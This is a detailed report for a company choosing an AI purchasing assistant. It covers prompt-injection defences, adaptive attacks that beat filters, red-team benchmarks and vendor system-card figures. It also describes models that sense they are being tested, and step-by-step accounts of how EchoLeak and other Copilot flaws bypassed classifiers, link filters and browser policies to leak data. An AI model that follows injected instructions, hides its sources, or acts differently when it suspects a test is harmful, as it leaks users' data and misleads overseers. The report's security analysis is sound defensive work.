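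| Defence | Fixed attacks succeed (420 cases) | Adaptive attacks succeed (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard stopped nine-tenths of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have worked, but on average none of the adaptive ones. It evidently does not take a strong attacker to get around a filter. The adaptive attackers did no better than the fixed templates against the undefended model. Most of them used attacking models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and several were limited to 80 to 260 queries. Prompt Sandwiching halved the success rate of both fixed and adaptive attacks, although the much stronger search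 by Nasr and colleagues had bypassed it.

He and colleagues think the defences fail because they classify text by whether it looks like an attack. The attacker can reword that text without changing its purpose. A filter trained to spot commands misses a request phrased as a description of what a meeting decided. A model trained on typical injections misses one written as a story about past events. MELON and Data Sentinel check for signs that a text has disturbed the model, so the attacker tells the model to finish its normal safety routine first.

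One possible remedy is to train the model on attacks generated by an adaptive attacker. When He and colleagues tried this, the attacker found two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them. The model learned to resist those two templates, but the success rate of a type of attack it had not seen in training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Their own defence, RETA, tries to fix both problems. Before each tool call, the model has to reason about whether anything in the latest outside text is meant to redirect it, and whether the planned call follows from the user's task. An attacker who can reword an offer still cannot change the buyer's question. Sending prices to an outside address does not follow from a request to compare three offers, even if the white paragraph contains an instruction to do so.

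RETA's training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model earns a reward for succeeding and a further reward for using an unfamiliar strategy. A language model compares each new attack with a dictionary of 32 known strategy elements and gives it a score E from 1 to 5 for how fully they explain it. The novelty reward is

r = 1 − (E − 1)/4

An attack therefore earns a novelty reward of 0 if the dictionary fully explains it and 1 if the dictionary cannot explain it. Every 50 training steps, successful attacks with a score of 1 or 2 update the dictionary, so repeating a trick earns less. In the second stage, the defending model trains on the successful attacks. It earns rewards for not carrying out the attacker's task, completing the user's task, and reasoning properly about the two questions.

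Under the six adaptive attacks, the average success rate against RETA was 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B. The highest rate for any single attack was 7.5%, or three of 40 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 18%, so the test does not establish that the true rate is below 10%. He et al. also chose and ran the attacks on their own defence, and other defences looked equally good until someone else attacked them.

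RETA had little effect on how many tasks Qwen3-4B completed when there was no attack. It completed 60.8% after training, compared with 61.9% before, though it used nearly twice as many tokens on office tasks. In several of the remaining failures, the model correctly labeled the injected goal as untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. In others, it refused to use outside information that the user's task required, such as a detail it needed to fill in a form.

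### Objections to the adaptive tests

The attackers in these experiments have advantages that a dishonest supplier lacks. They know the user's exact request and can try hundreds of times, and the contestants could also watch the agent's reasoning. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they were testing whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They consider a defence insecure if someone can break it with a day's work on rented hardware.

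Difficulty does matter to a company judging whether an attack would be worth someone's while, and the query counts partly measure it. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, half of the successful searches needed no more than 14 queries, which cost almost nothing. A supplier could hardly send the pump manufacturer 14 versions of an offer, but it might buy the same assistant and practise on its own copy. The experiments don't show how well a practised attack would then work on the manufacturer's documents and settings, because Nasr and colleagues and He and colleagues optimised each attack against the system on which they scored it.

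Attack strength also varies from one experiment to another. In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reported that models' measured resistance fell as the attacking models became stronger. It also shows that adaptive attacks can achieve little. On the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used, an existing attack program succeeded in two, and the paper's adaptive attack succeeded in six within 25 queries. Nasr and colleagues had succeeded in nearly all of them on Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually with fewer than 25 queries. A resistance figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports which attacker was used and how many queries it was allowed.

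Another complaint is that researchers test each defence alone, while a real product combines several. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) gives a small example from the developer of an open-source set of detectors. One detector, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, caught every attack that was long enough for it to analyse but none of the shorter ones. The full set caught all 20 of the short attacks. However, these attacks exploited a weakness in one detector, and an attacker facing the full set would look for text that gets past all of them. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, but they still recommend filters as one layer of protection because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

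The experiments also leave out an important class of defence, systems such as CaMeL that decide which actions to take from the user's request before the model reads any outside text. Nasr et al. skipped these because the injected text could not affect the plan in most of their scenarios, so the attack was bound to fail. They add that such systems suit only some tasks. He et al. left them out for a similar reason. The poor results for prompts, filters and training therefore do not apply to software that controls actions from outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing that software just as severely, with an attacker who knows the policy and tries to forge the labels that record where data came from and to persuade the user to approve a bad action.

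### When the attack search fails

*RAISED*, an October 2026 paper, shows that surviving an adaptive attack does not prove a system is secure, even if adaptive attacks are the better test. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues trained models to respond to a document containing an injection as the original model would respond to the same document without it. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attack success rate against Google's Gemma-4-12B fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the model completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before.

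They then tried PISmith, a reinforcement-learning attack that He and colleagues had also used. For most combinations of model and defence, the attack never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. Dhouib and colleagues left these runs out of their results rather than present them as a perfect score, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They claimed resistance only to fixed attacks.

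A search can fail because the defence is strong, or because the attacker is weak, badly tuned or starting from the wrong place. One way to tell these apart is to run the same attack on the undefended model. If the attack fails there too, the test was not working. If it succeeds there but fails against the defence, the defence has at least made that attack harder. The RETA results from He and colleagues pass this check, since PISmith succeeded in 25% of cases on undefended Qwen3-4B and 2.5% with RETA. Another kind of attack might still do better, as human attackers did in the 29 scenarios, of which the search attack broke only 69%.

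### From a benchmark to a finished product

Fixed tests can mislead a buyer about which of two defences is stronger, as well as how strong each one is. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) compared two ways of training models to ignore injected text, one applied to the model's written output and the other to its internal activations. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, output training looked much better in one set of fixed tests, where attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against 29.6% for activation training. When an attacker was trained on each defended model, the order reversed, and attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time with output training and 37.0% with activation training. The tests involved single questions and answers, not agents with tools, but a company comparing two products by their fixed-test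 scores could likewise choose the weaker one.

A successful adaptive attack shows that a defence can fail with the model and task tested, so a vendor that relies on the same defence needs to explain what else would stop the attack. The success rate is harder to apply to other systems. A 96% rate on AgentDojo does not mean that 96% of hostile offers would fool the purchasing assistant, because most suppliers would not spend hundreds of queries perfecting an offer. The product might also ask the buyer before sending an email, or the vendor might notice a customer account running hundreds of failed attacks.

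Other differences make a product riskier than the benchmark. He and colleagues note that their tests cover one user, one session and one injected text, with the outcome judged when the session ends, but not an attacker who returns over several weeks or instructions that stay in the assistant's memory and take effect later. The pump manufacturer's contract archive keeps suppliers' documents for years, and any of them could enter the model's input long after the offer it came with.

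## Attack rates measured on current models

Nasr and colleagues attacked models from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since trained newer models heavily against prompt injection, and the best of them resist nearly all individual attempts in some demanding tests. Anthropic publishes particularly detailed figures in its system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that accompany each model. The attack success rates for its Claude Opus 4.8 model range from under 1% to more than 60%, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets, where the hostile text appears, and which safeguards are running.

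### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred attempts

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates of up to 92%.

These figures come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, built by Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests and sells testing tools. According to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 system card, thousands of expert red-teamers refined attacks in Gray Swan's online arena, and Gray Swan then selected those that worked on several models. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that attackers eventually beat all 50 agents in the arena, a 100% attack success rate, but caused only about one policy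 violation in every 25 chats. That 4% rate is closer to what an attacker achieves in one conversation.

Anthropic published two ART charts for Opus 4.5. One covers only indirect injection, and the other adds direct injection and jailbreaking, which raised the rates for every model. The 63% figure probably belongs to the broader chart, since indirect attacks alone succeeded far less often against later Claude models. Attackers given 100 attempts, for example, succeeded 15.9% of the time against Sonnet 4.6. The 63% figure is therefore probably not the rate for hostile supplier offers, which are indirect attacks.

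If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates are lower, and the gap is much wider at 100 attempts than at ten.

The likely reason is that some cases are much harder to break than others. For example, each attempt might have a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%.

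| Attempts | Measured | If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance | If 63% of cases were breakable and 37% were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

This simple model fits the data almost exactly. Real cases surely vary more gradually, but any such variation has the same effect. Early attempts break the weak cases, and later ones mostly hit cases that resist all the attacker's methods. The average rate therefore describes few companies well. A series of ten attempts would succeed about 54% of the time if the purchasing assistant's work resembled the weak cases. If it resembled the strong ones, a thousand attacks of the same kinds might all fail, though a new kind might succeed.

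### The newer Gray Swan benchmark

By mid-2026, several successive Claude models had scored at or near the best possible on ART, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic replaced it with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark in the Claude Opus 5 system card, published in July.

The new benchmark builds on a contest in concealed attacks run by Dziemian and colleagues. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least once. For the benchmark, participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, tool use and work on a graphical desktop. They tried to make the models take harmful actions that nobody could undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. After removing duplicates,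 the benchmark's developers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across models.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Within 15 if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Fifteen attempts on Opus 5 were less likely to succeed than one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The most resistant model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did much worse than Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9%. A product that uses a smaller model to save money may therefore be much easier to attack than the developer's best results suggest.

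The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by nearly two-thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which faced the same attacks two months apart. Opus 4.5's 63% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't show that attacks became 30 times less effective in eight months, because those two tests used different attacks and scenarios and allowed different numbers of attempts (100 and 15).

Comparisons between developers also need care, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include some. This difference does not obviously favor Claude. The comparison does disadvantage Gemini 3.1 Pro, because contestants attacked it directly while producing the benchmark's attacks, whereas models outside the contest face only attacks written for other models. Anthropic says this makes Gemini's result not directly comparable.

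### Coding tools, desktops and browsers

A model's resistance to attack also varies by surface, the setting in which the attack occurs. VentureBeat reports an example from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of scenarios. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

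The desktop result probably rests on few scenarios. Anthropic's later desktop test has 14, and the rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 out of 14. If Opus 4.6 was also tested on 14, the safeguards reduced the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 11 to 8.

For Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The table shows results without safeguards and with "extended thinking", a setting in which the model reasons in writing before it acts.

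| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8: successful attempts | Opus 4.8: scenarios broken | Opus 5: successful attempts | Opus 5: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Graphical desktop | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

Opus 5 improved on every surface. In coding, successful attempts fell by a factor of more than 12, but the number of scenarios broken fell only from 23 to 13. An attacker with 200 attempts could still break about a third of the coding scenarios.

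Which model is safest also depends on the surface. In the browser test, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, fewer than against Opus 5. Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model, did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding, but 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded in the browser. Settings also matter. Without extended thinking, 17.44% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded in coding and 17.8% in the browser. Turning on extended thinking lowered the coding rate but raised the browser rate.

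If the pump manufacturer's purchasing assistant reads supplier files and calls a few tools, the IPI results are probably the closest guide. If it also logs in to supplier websites through a browser, the browser results matter more, and upgrading to a more capable model could make the assistant easier to attack.

### What safeguards add

Anthropic puts two main safeguards against injection around its models. Probes are small detectors, trained on the model's internal activity, that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. "Auto mode", available in some products, adds a second check, a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

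In its May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that safeguards cut successful browser attacks from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%, and the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 62.8% to 3.9%. The safeguards were less effective with Sonnet 4.6, where the success rate per attempt fell from 50.7% to 23.6%. A vendor's claim that its product has injection detection is therefore weak evidence of security, because the result depends on the model that the detector protects.

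Safeguards barely helped Opus 4.8 on the graphical desktop. They reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. The extra scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and Anthropic found no statistically significant change. Safeguards that stop about a quarter of otherwise successful attempts will do little against an attacker who can make 200 attempts, unless someone notices the failures and blocks the attacker.

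With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's earlier admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of browser attacks, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Professional red-teamers also developed these attacks against the older Opus 4.7. The test does not show how well the red-teamers would do if they could watch auto mode block an attack and then revise it.

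The same attacks had broken most of the scenarios on Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so Opus 5 with auto mode gives real protection against a skilled attacker who cannot practice on it first. Anthropic says its Cowork product, which the browser test used, never runs entirely without safeguards. A purchasing assistant that another company builds on the same model may not have those safeguards.

### Old attacks, new attackers

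Attack rates can fall because models improve or because the attacks are out of date, and Anthropic's coding results show how hard it is to tell which. Anthropic attacks its models in coding and desktop tests with Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice. In late 2025, a single Shade attempt against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time in coding tests, and within 200 attempts it succeeded in 10% of the scenarios. Six months later, the figures for Opus 4.8 were 7.03% and 57.5%.

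The newer model's much worse results came against a stronger attacker. Shade's standard version could no longer find any successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan and Anthropic trained a stronger version against several older Claude models. Anthropic warns against comparing the stronger version's results with those in earlier cards. The browser test also became harder. Opus 4.8 had near-zero attack rates on the previous version, but 31.5% of attempts succeeded after professional red-teamers wrote new attacks for more complicated websites. The near-zero result mainly showed that the earlier test was too easy, so it would have been a poor basis for buying a browser agent.

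Newer models are sometimes easier to attack than their predecessors. Against the same stronger attacker, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 2.34% with Opus 4.7 to 7.03% with Opus 4.8 in coding, and from 0.46% to 7.14% on the graphical desktop. Opus 4.8 was less likely to mistake harmless text for an attack, and Anthropic considered it a better trade-off between resistance and false alarms. That trade-off may well suit a company whose suppliers often send harmless requests such as "please reply by Friday", but an automatic model upgrade can change the balance without anyone at the company deciding to.

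Opus 5's coding result may overstate its improvement over Opus 4.8, because the model faced an attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier models. Live contests reduce this problem because people attack the current model directly. Gray Swan ran a one-week contest for Opus 4.8 with 12 scenarios, and entrants did not know which model they were attacking. Opus 4.8 again ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other developers. Anthropic was still preparing a similar contest for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

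Anthropic also notes that its adaptive tests, like those by Nasr and colleagues, give attackers advantages they would usually lack in practice. The rates could therefore be too high for an ordinary supplier and too low for an attacker with newer techniques.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 red-teamers in its November 2026 contest, which offered prizes. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke anything. The contestants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of these produced a break. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These are not injection rates, because Gray Swan uses its contests to collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections.

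### OpenAI's automated attacker

The shortage of skilled attackers matters less if a machine can do the work. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, using as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, rewarding it for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders for resisting while still completing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

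OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the contest arena from Dziemian and colleagues, using scenarios that were not in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In the earlier experiments by Nasr and colleagues, people had done better than the automated search. The two results used different models and contestants, but they suggest that models trained to attack can now outperform people at finding successful attacks.

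GPT-Red also attacked a working product, a vending machine in OpenAI's office that an AI agent runs. Andon Labs, which tests agents in real businesses, built it. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on, which showed the agent's tool calls. GPT-Red then used the resulting attack on the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. The agent cut an expensive item to the minimum price of $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and said new safeguards were in testing.

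An attack practised on a simulated copy of the vending machine also worked on the real one, a possibility the benchmark experiments had left open. However, the simulation was a close match, and GPT-Red is not available to outsiders.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, it fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capability and tested separately for needless refusals.

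These are large gains, but an attack hidden in a supplier's offer is an indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that success rates were higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI reports scores above 97% on several of its indirect tests for developer tools and browsing. On the IPI benchmark, however, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every model since GPT-5.3, so GPT-5.5 had already received some of the same training. Even so, the nearly equal scores suggest that resistance to one attacker's methods does not fully carry over to attacks from other sources.

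OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, improved more clearly. OpenAI describes it as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company's test supports this.

### Attacks on office work

That test is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which places attacks inside long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor is a security company that shares its name with the defence by Shi and colleagues. It started from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and added hostile text modelled on attacks that its researchers had found in real products. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems.

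The tasks are closer to the purchasing assistant's work than those in most benchmarks, and the results cover newer models than Anthropic's July figures. The leaderboard shows the share of test cases in which attacks succeeded. It labels the results k = 5, which in Gray Swan's notation would mean success within five attempts.

| Model | Attacks succeed (95% margin) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% (±2.2) |
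| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% (±2.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% (±7.1) |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% (±4.0) |

The two Gemini models are too close to rank with confidence, and so are GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models. The larger differences are clear. Attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol, and little more than a third as often against Grok 4.7 as against Grok 4.5. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, had the same attack success rate as Claude Opus 5, released in July. A company that picks a model for its price or general ability could end up with one whose attack success rate is anywhere from 2% to 91%.

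Opus 5 scored 10.0% here but 2.0% on the IPI benchmark, where attackers had 15 attempts. Both figures are valid. PromptArmor built its test with recent attacks and long tasks, partly because older attacks no longer worked on leading models. It also sells security services, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. It advertises its high attack success rates and describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark whose attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic and OpenAI have the opposite incentive when they test their own models. The most useful findings are those that both kinds of source support, such as GPT-6 Astra's improvement.

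### The product around the model

These scores were measured on a model with particular tools and settings. A purchasing assistant's vendor may well quote one to show that its product is secure, but the vendor may have changed all of those tools and settings. It may have connected the company's payment system, removed a confirmation step, or left out the probes that Anthropic uses in its own products.

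The product may not use the advertised model for every request. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Claude Fable 5.2's safety classifiers block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers it with the older Opus 4.8. A purchasing assistant would seldom trigger this switch, but an agent that helps a security team read bug reports from outsiders might. Opus 4.8 resisted injection less well than Opus 5 on every surface Anthropic tested.

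Buyers have also had trouble finding comparable figures. When VentureBeat compared vendors in 2026, it found that Anthropic had published injection results for Opus 4.8 on four surfaces. OpenAI had published results for GPT-5.5 on one, covering known attacks on its connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. Meta's only results came from AgentDojo, the benchmark whose fixed attacks many models could resist by then. Where figures are missing, a buyer has to rely on outside tests or run its own. A missing figure is not evidence of a weak model, since Google's later models did well when PromptArmor tested them.

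### Attacks that nobody has thought of yet

A benchmark contains only attacks that were already known when it was built. An early version of GPT-Red found a new type of direct injection that imitates the target model's own written reasoning. The attack's highest success rate against GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had already released, was at least 95%. Customers could not have learned about this weakness from earlier benchmark scores for GPT-5.1.

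OpenAI trained later models against this attack, and it now succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found the weakness first, which is the main reason to have such an attacking model. Outsiders can also train attacking models, though probably with far less computing power. The practical question for the pump manufacturer is how quickly its vendor would adopt a more resistant model after such a discovery, because an assistant that stays on an old model keeps its weaknesses after the attack becomes public.

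### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Test scenarios often have telltale features, such as invented company names or an unusually convenient secret for the attacker to steal. If these features make a model more careful, its measured attack rate will understate the rate in ordinary work, where a hostile paragraph sits among genuine invoices.

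Anthropic has looked for awareness of testing in its broader behavioral tests. Opus 4.8 very consistently rated records of real use within Anthropic as more realistic than most test records. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of testing, its behavior changed only moderately. Opus 5 said it suspected a test less often than several earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic could not identify why. But such counts can miss awareness that a model doesn't express. Anthropic analyzed Opus 5's internal activity and found cases in which the model was aware of a grader without saying so.

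The trend reversed with the next models. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. The tests covered general behavior, so they do not show whether suspicion raises or lowers injection rates, or by how much. A suspicious model might examine an odd paragraph more closely, or it might follow the instructions because it thinks the email account is fake. The pump manufacturer could reduce the problem by placing test attacks among copies of its real offers and contracts, which would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

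## Repeated data-theft flaws in Microsoft Copilot

Attack rates measured on a model alone don't account for a finished product's filters, display code and access to a company's real files. Microsoft 365 Copilot has all of these, and since 2025 outside researchers have repeatedly shown how an attacker could steal data through it. Microsoft has fixed every flaw described here. The cases are informative because the researchers explain how each protection behaved under a simple test and how they got past it.

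### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot send out a user's private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and it became public on 11 June as EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. Reddy and Gujral (2025) wrote an academic case study, *EchoLeak*, but they took the details of the attack from Aim Labs and did not test it independently.

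Outsiders can attack a company's Copilot by email, even though the product looked closed to them because only employees can use it. Copilot searches the user's mailbox for material relevant to a question, and that material can include an attacker's email. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, only keep using Copilot as usual.

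Copilot's search first had to find the email. An email about one subject would normally turn up only when the user asked about that subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email divided into sections, each presented as a guide to a common staff topic such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. Search systems often split long texts and index the pieces separately, so one email could match many questions. A tester who sent a short hostile email and then asked about something else might have seen no effect because Copilot had not retrieved the email.

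Microsoft's injection classifiers were meant to stop hostile instructions before they reached the model. According to Reddy and Gujral, the classifiers would have flagged a blunt order addressed to Copilot, so a tester who tried one would have seen the protection work. But Aim Labs worded its instructions as requests to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifiers let the email through.

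The instructions told the model to put private data into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, so a tester who asked for an ordinary link would have seen it disappear. But Markdown also allows the link text and the address to be in separate places, and Copilot's filter missed links written this way. At this point the attack worked only if the user clicked the link.

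Aim Labs removed the need for a click by having Copilot write an image in the same form, since browsers load images automatically. The next barrier was the page's Content Security Policy, which lists the sites the browser may load content from. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked the request. A tester would have seen a broken image and an entry in the browser's log showing that the request was correctly blocked.

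The list of allowed addresses included many of Microsoft's own, and Aim Labs looked for one that would pass a request on. A SharePoint address did so only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams address worked without that condition. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Microsoft server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data. The policy didn't block the server's request because it covers only requests made by the browser.

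Copilot usually cites its sources, which might have led a suspicious user to the email. In the email, the attacker asked the reader not to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. Reddy and Gujral write that the victim would have noticed at most an apparently broken link or image. A tester who checked the classifier, the link filter and the browser policy separately, using the obvious attack on each, would have passed all three.

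The attack could reach anything in the model's input during that conversation, but not everything the company owned. The input included the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's email, Teams messages, OneDrive and SharePoint. The attacker didn't need to name a file in the email, only to ask for the most sensitive item in the input. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", a case of Hardy's confused deputy in which text from outside the company causes the model to use data from inside it.

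Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers did not have to act and that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, scoring its severity 9.3 out of 10. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. They also recommend marking outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. These measures might well have stopped this email, but Nasr and colleagues later defeated Spotlighting, a defence of the same kind.

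### Reprompt and a safeguard that worked once

In January 2026, the data-security company Varonis reported the next named flaw, which was in Copilot Personal, the consumer product. Its report, *Reprompt*, describes a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site with a question written into the address. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot opened and ran the question as though the victim had typed it. The attack could expose data including the victim's name, location, recently opened files and past conversations.

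The attack used Copilot's ability to open web pages to send data out. Copilot had a safeguard against this. When researchers at Varonis asked it to open an address containing a secret phrase, it removed the phrase. When they told it to do everything twice and compare the results, the second request contained the phrase. The safeguard applied only to the first request, so a demonstration that made only one request would not have revealed the flaw.

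The attacker's server could also answer each request with a new instruction based on what it had just received, so inspecting the original link would have revealed little about what the attacker was taking. The exchange continued even after the victim closed the Copilot tab.

BeyondMachines' *Reprompt* says the flaw was reported to Microsoft on 31 August 2025 and patched on 13 January 2026. Varonis correctly said that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it later got the same entry method to work on that product.

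### Different apps, different protections

In March 2026 Microsoft published CVE-2026-26133, a flaw that Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso had found. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes an email that ended with instructions for Copilot, which the sender could hide from human readers. The instructions were to add a security alert with a link when the recipient asked Copilot for a summary.

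Permiso tried this in three places where users can ask for a summary. When the email was short and the instruction obvious, Copilot detected the attack and refused to summarise. With a longer and more natural email, the results depended on where the user asked. Outlook's "Summarize" button sometimes ignored the instruction and gave a normal summary. The Copilot pane in Outlook was usually more cautious, though it followed the instruction in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's text to the end of a normal summary. A company that tested only Outlook could have drawn the wrong conclusion about Teams, and few users would expect the two to differ.

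In one test, the injected text made Copilot look up recent Teams messages and put their content into the link. Copilot might also have been able to access OneDrive and SharePoint files, depending on the user's permissions and the company's settings. The data left only if the user clicked the link, and the false alert encouraged a click by claiming that someone had signed in from an unknown device. Permiso cautions that link scanning and other controls could still prevent the theft.

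Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days of the report on 23 January, began releasing fixes by 17 February and finished on 11 March. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), which copies Microsoft's ratings, lists a score of 7.1 and no known exploitation. GCVE's CVE record (2026) lists older versions of the Android app as vulnerable, so part of the fix probably reached users as an app update.

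Microsoft had finished fixing another enterprise flaw, CVE-2026-24299, six days earlier. Johann Rehberger's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on Embrace The Red, describes an attack through a shared Word document. The user opened Copilot beside the document and typed only a greeting. Instructions in the document made Copilot find an email and put its contents into the web address of a font on Rehberger's server. When the browser requested the font, it sent the email's contents to the server.

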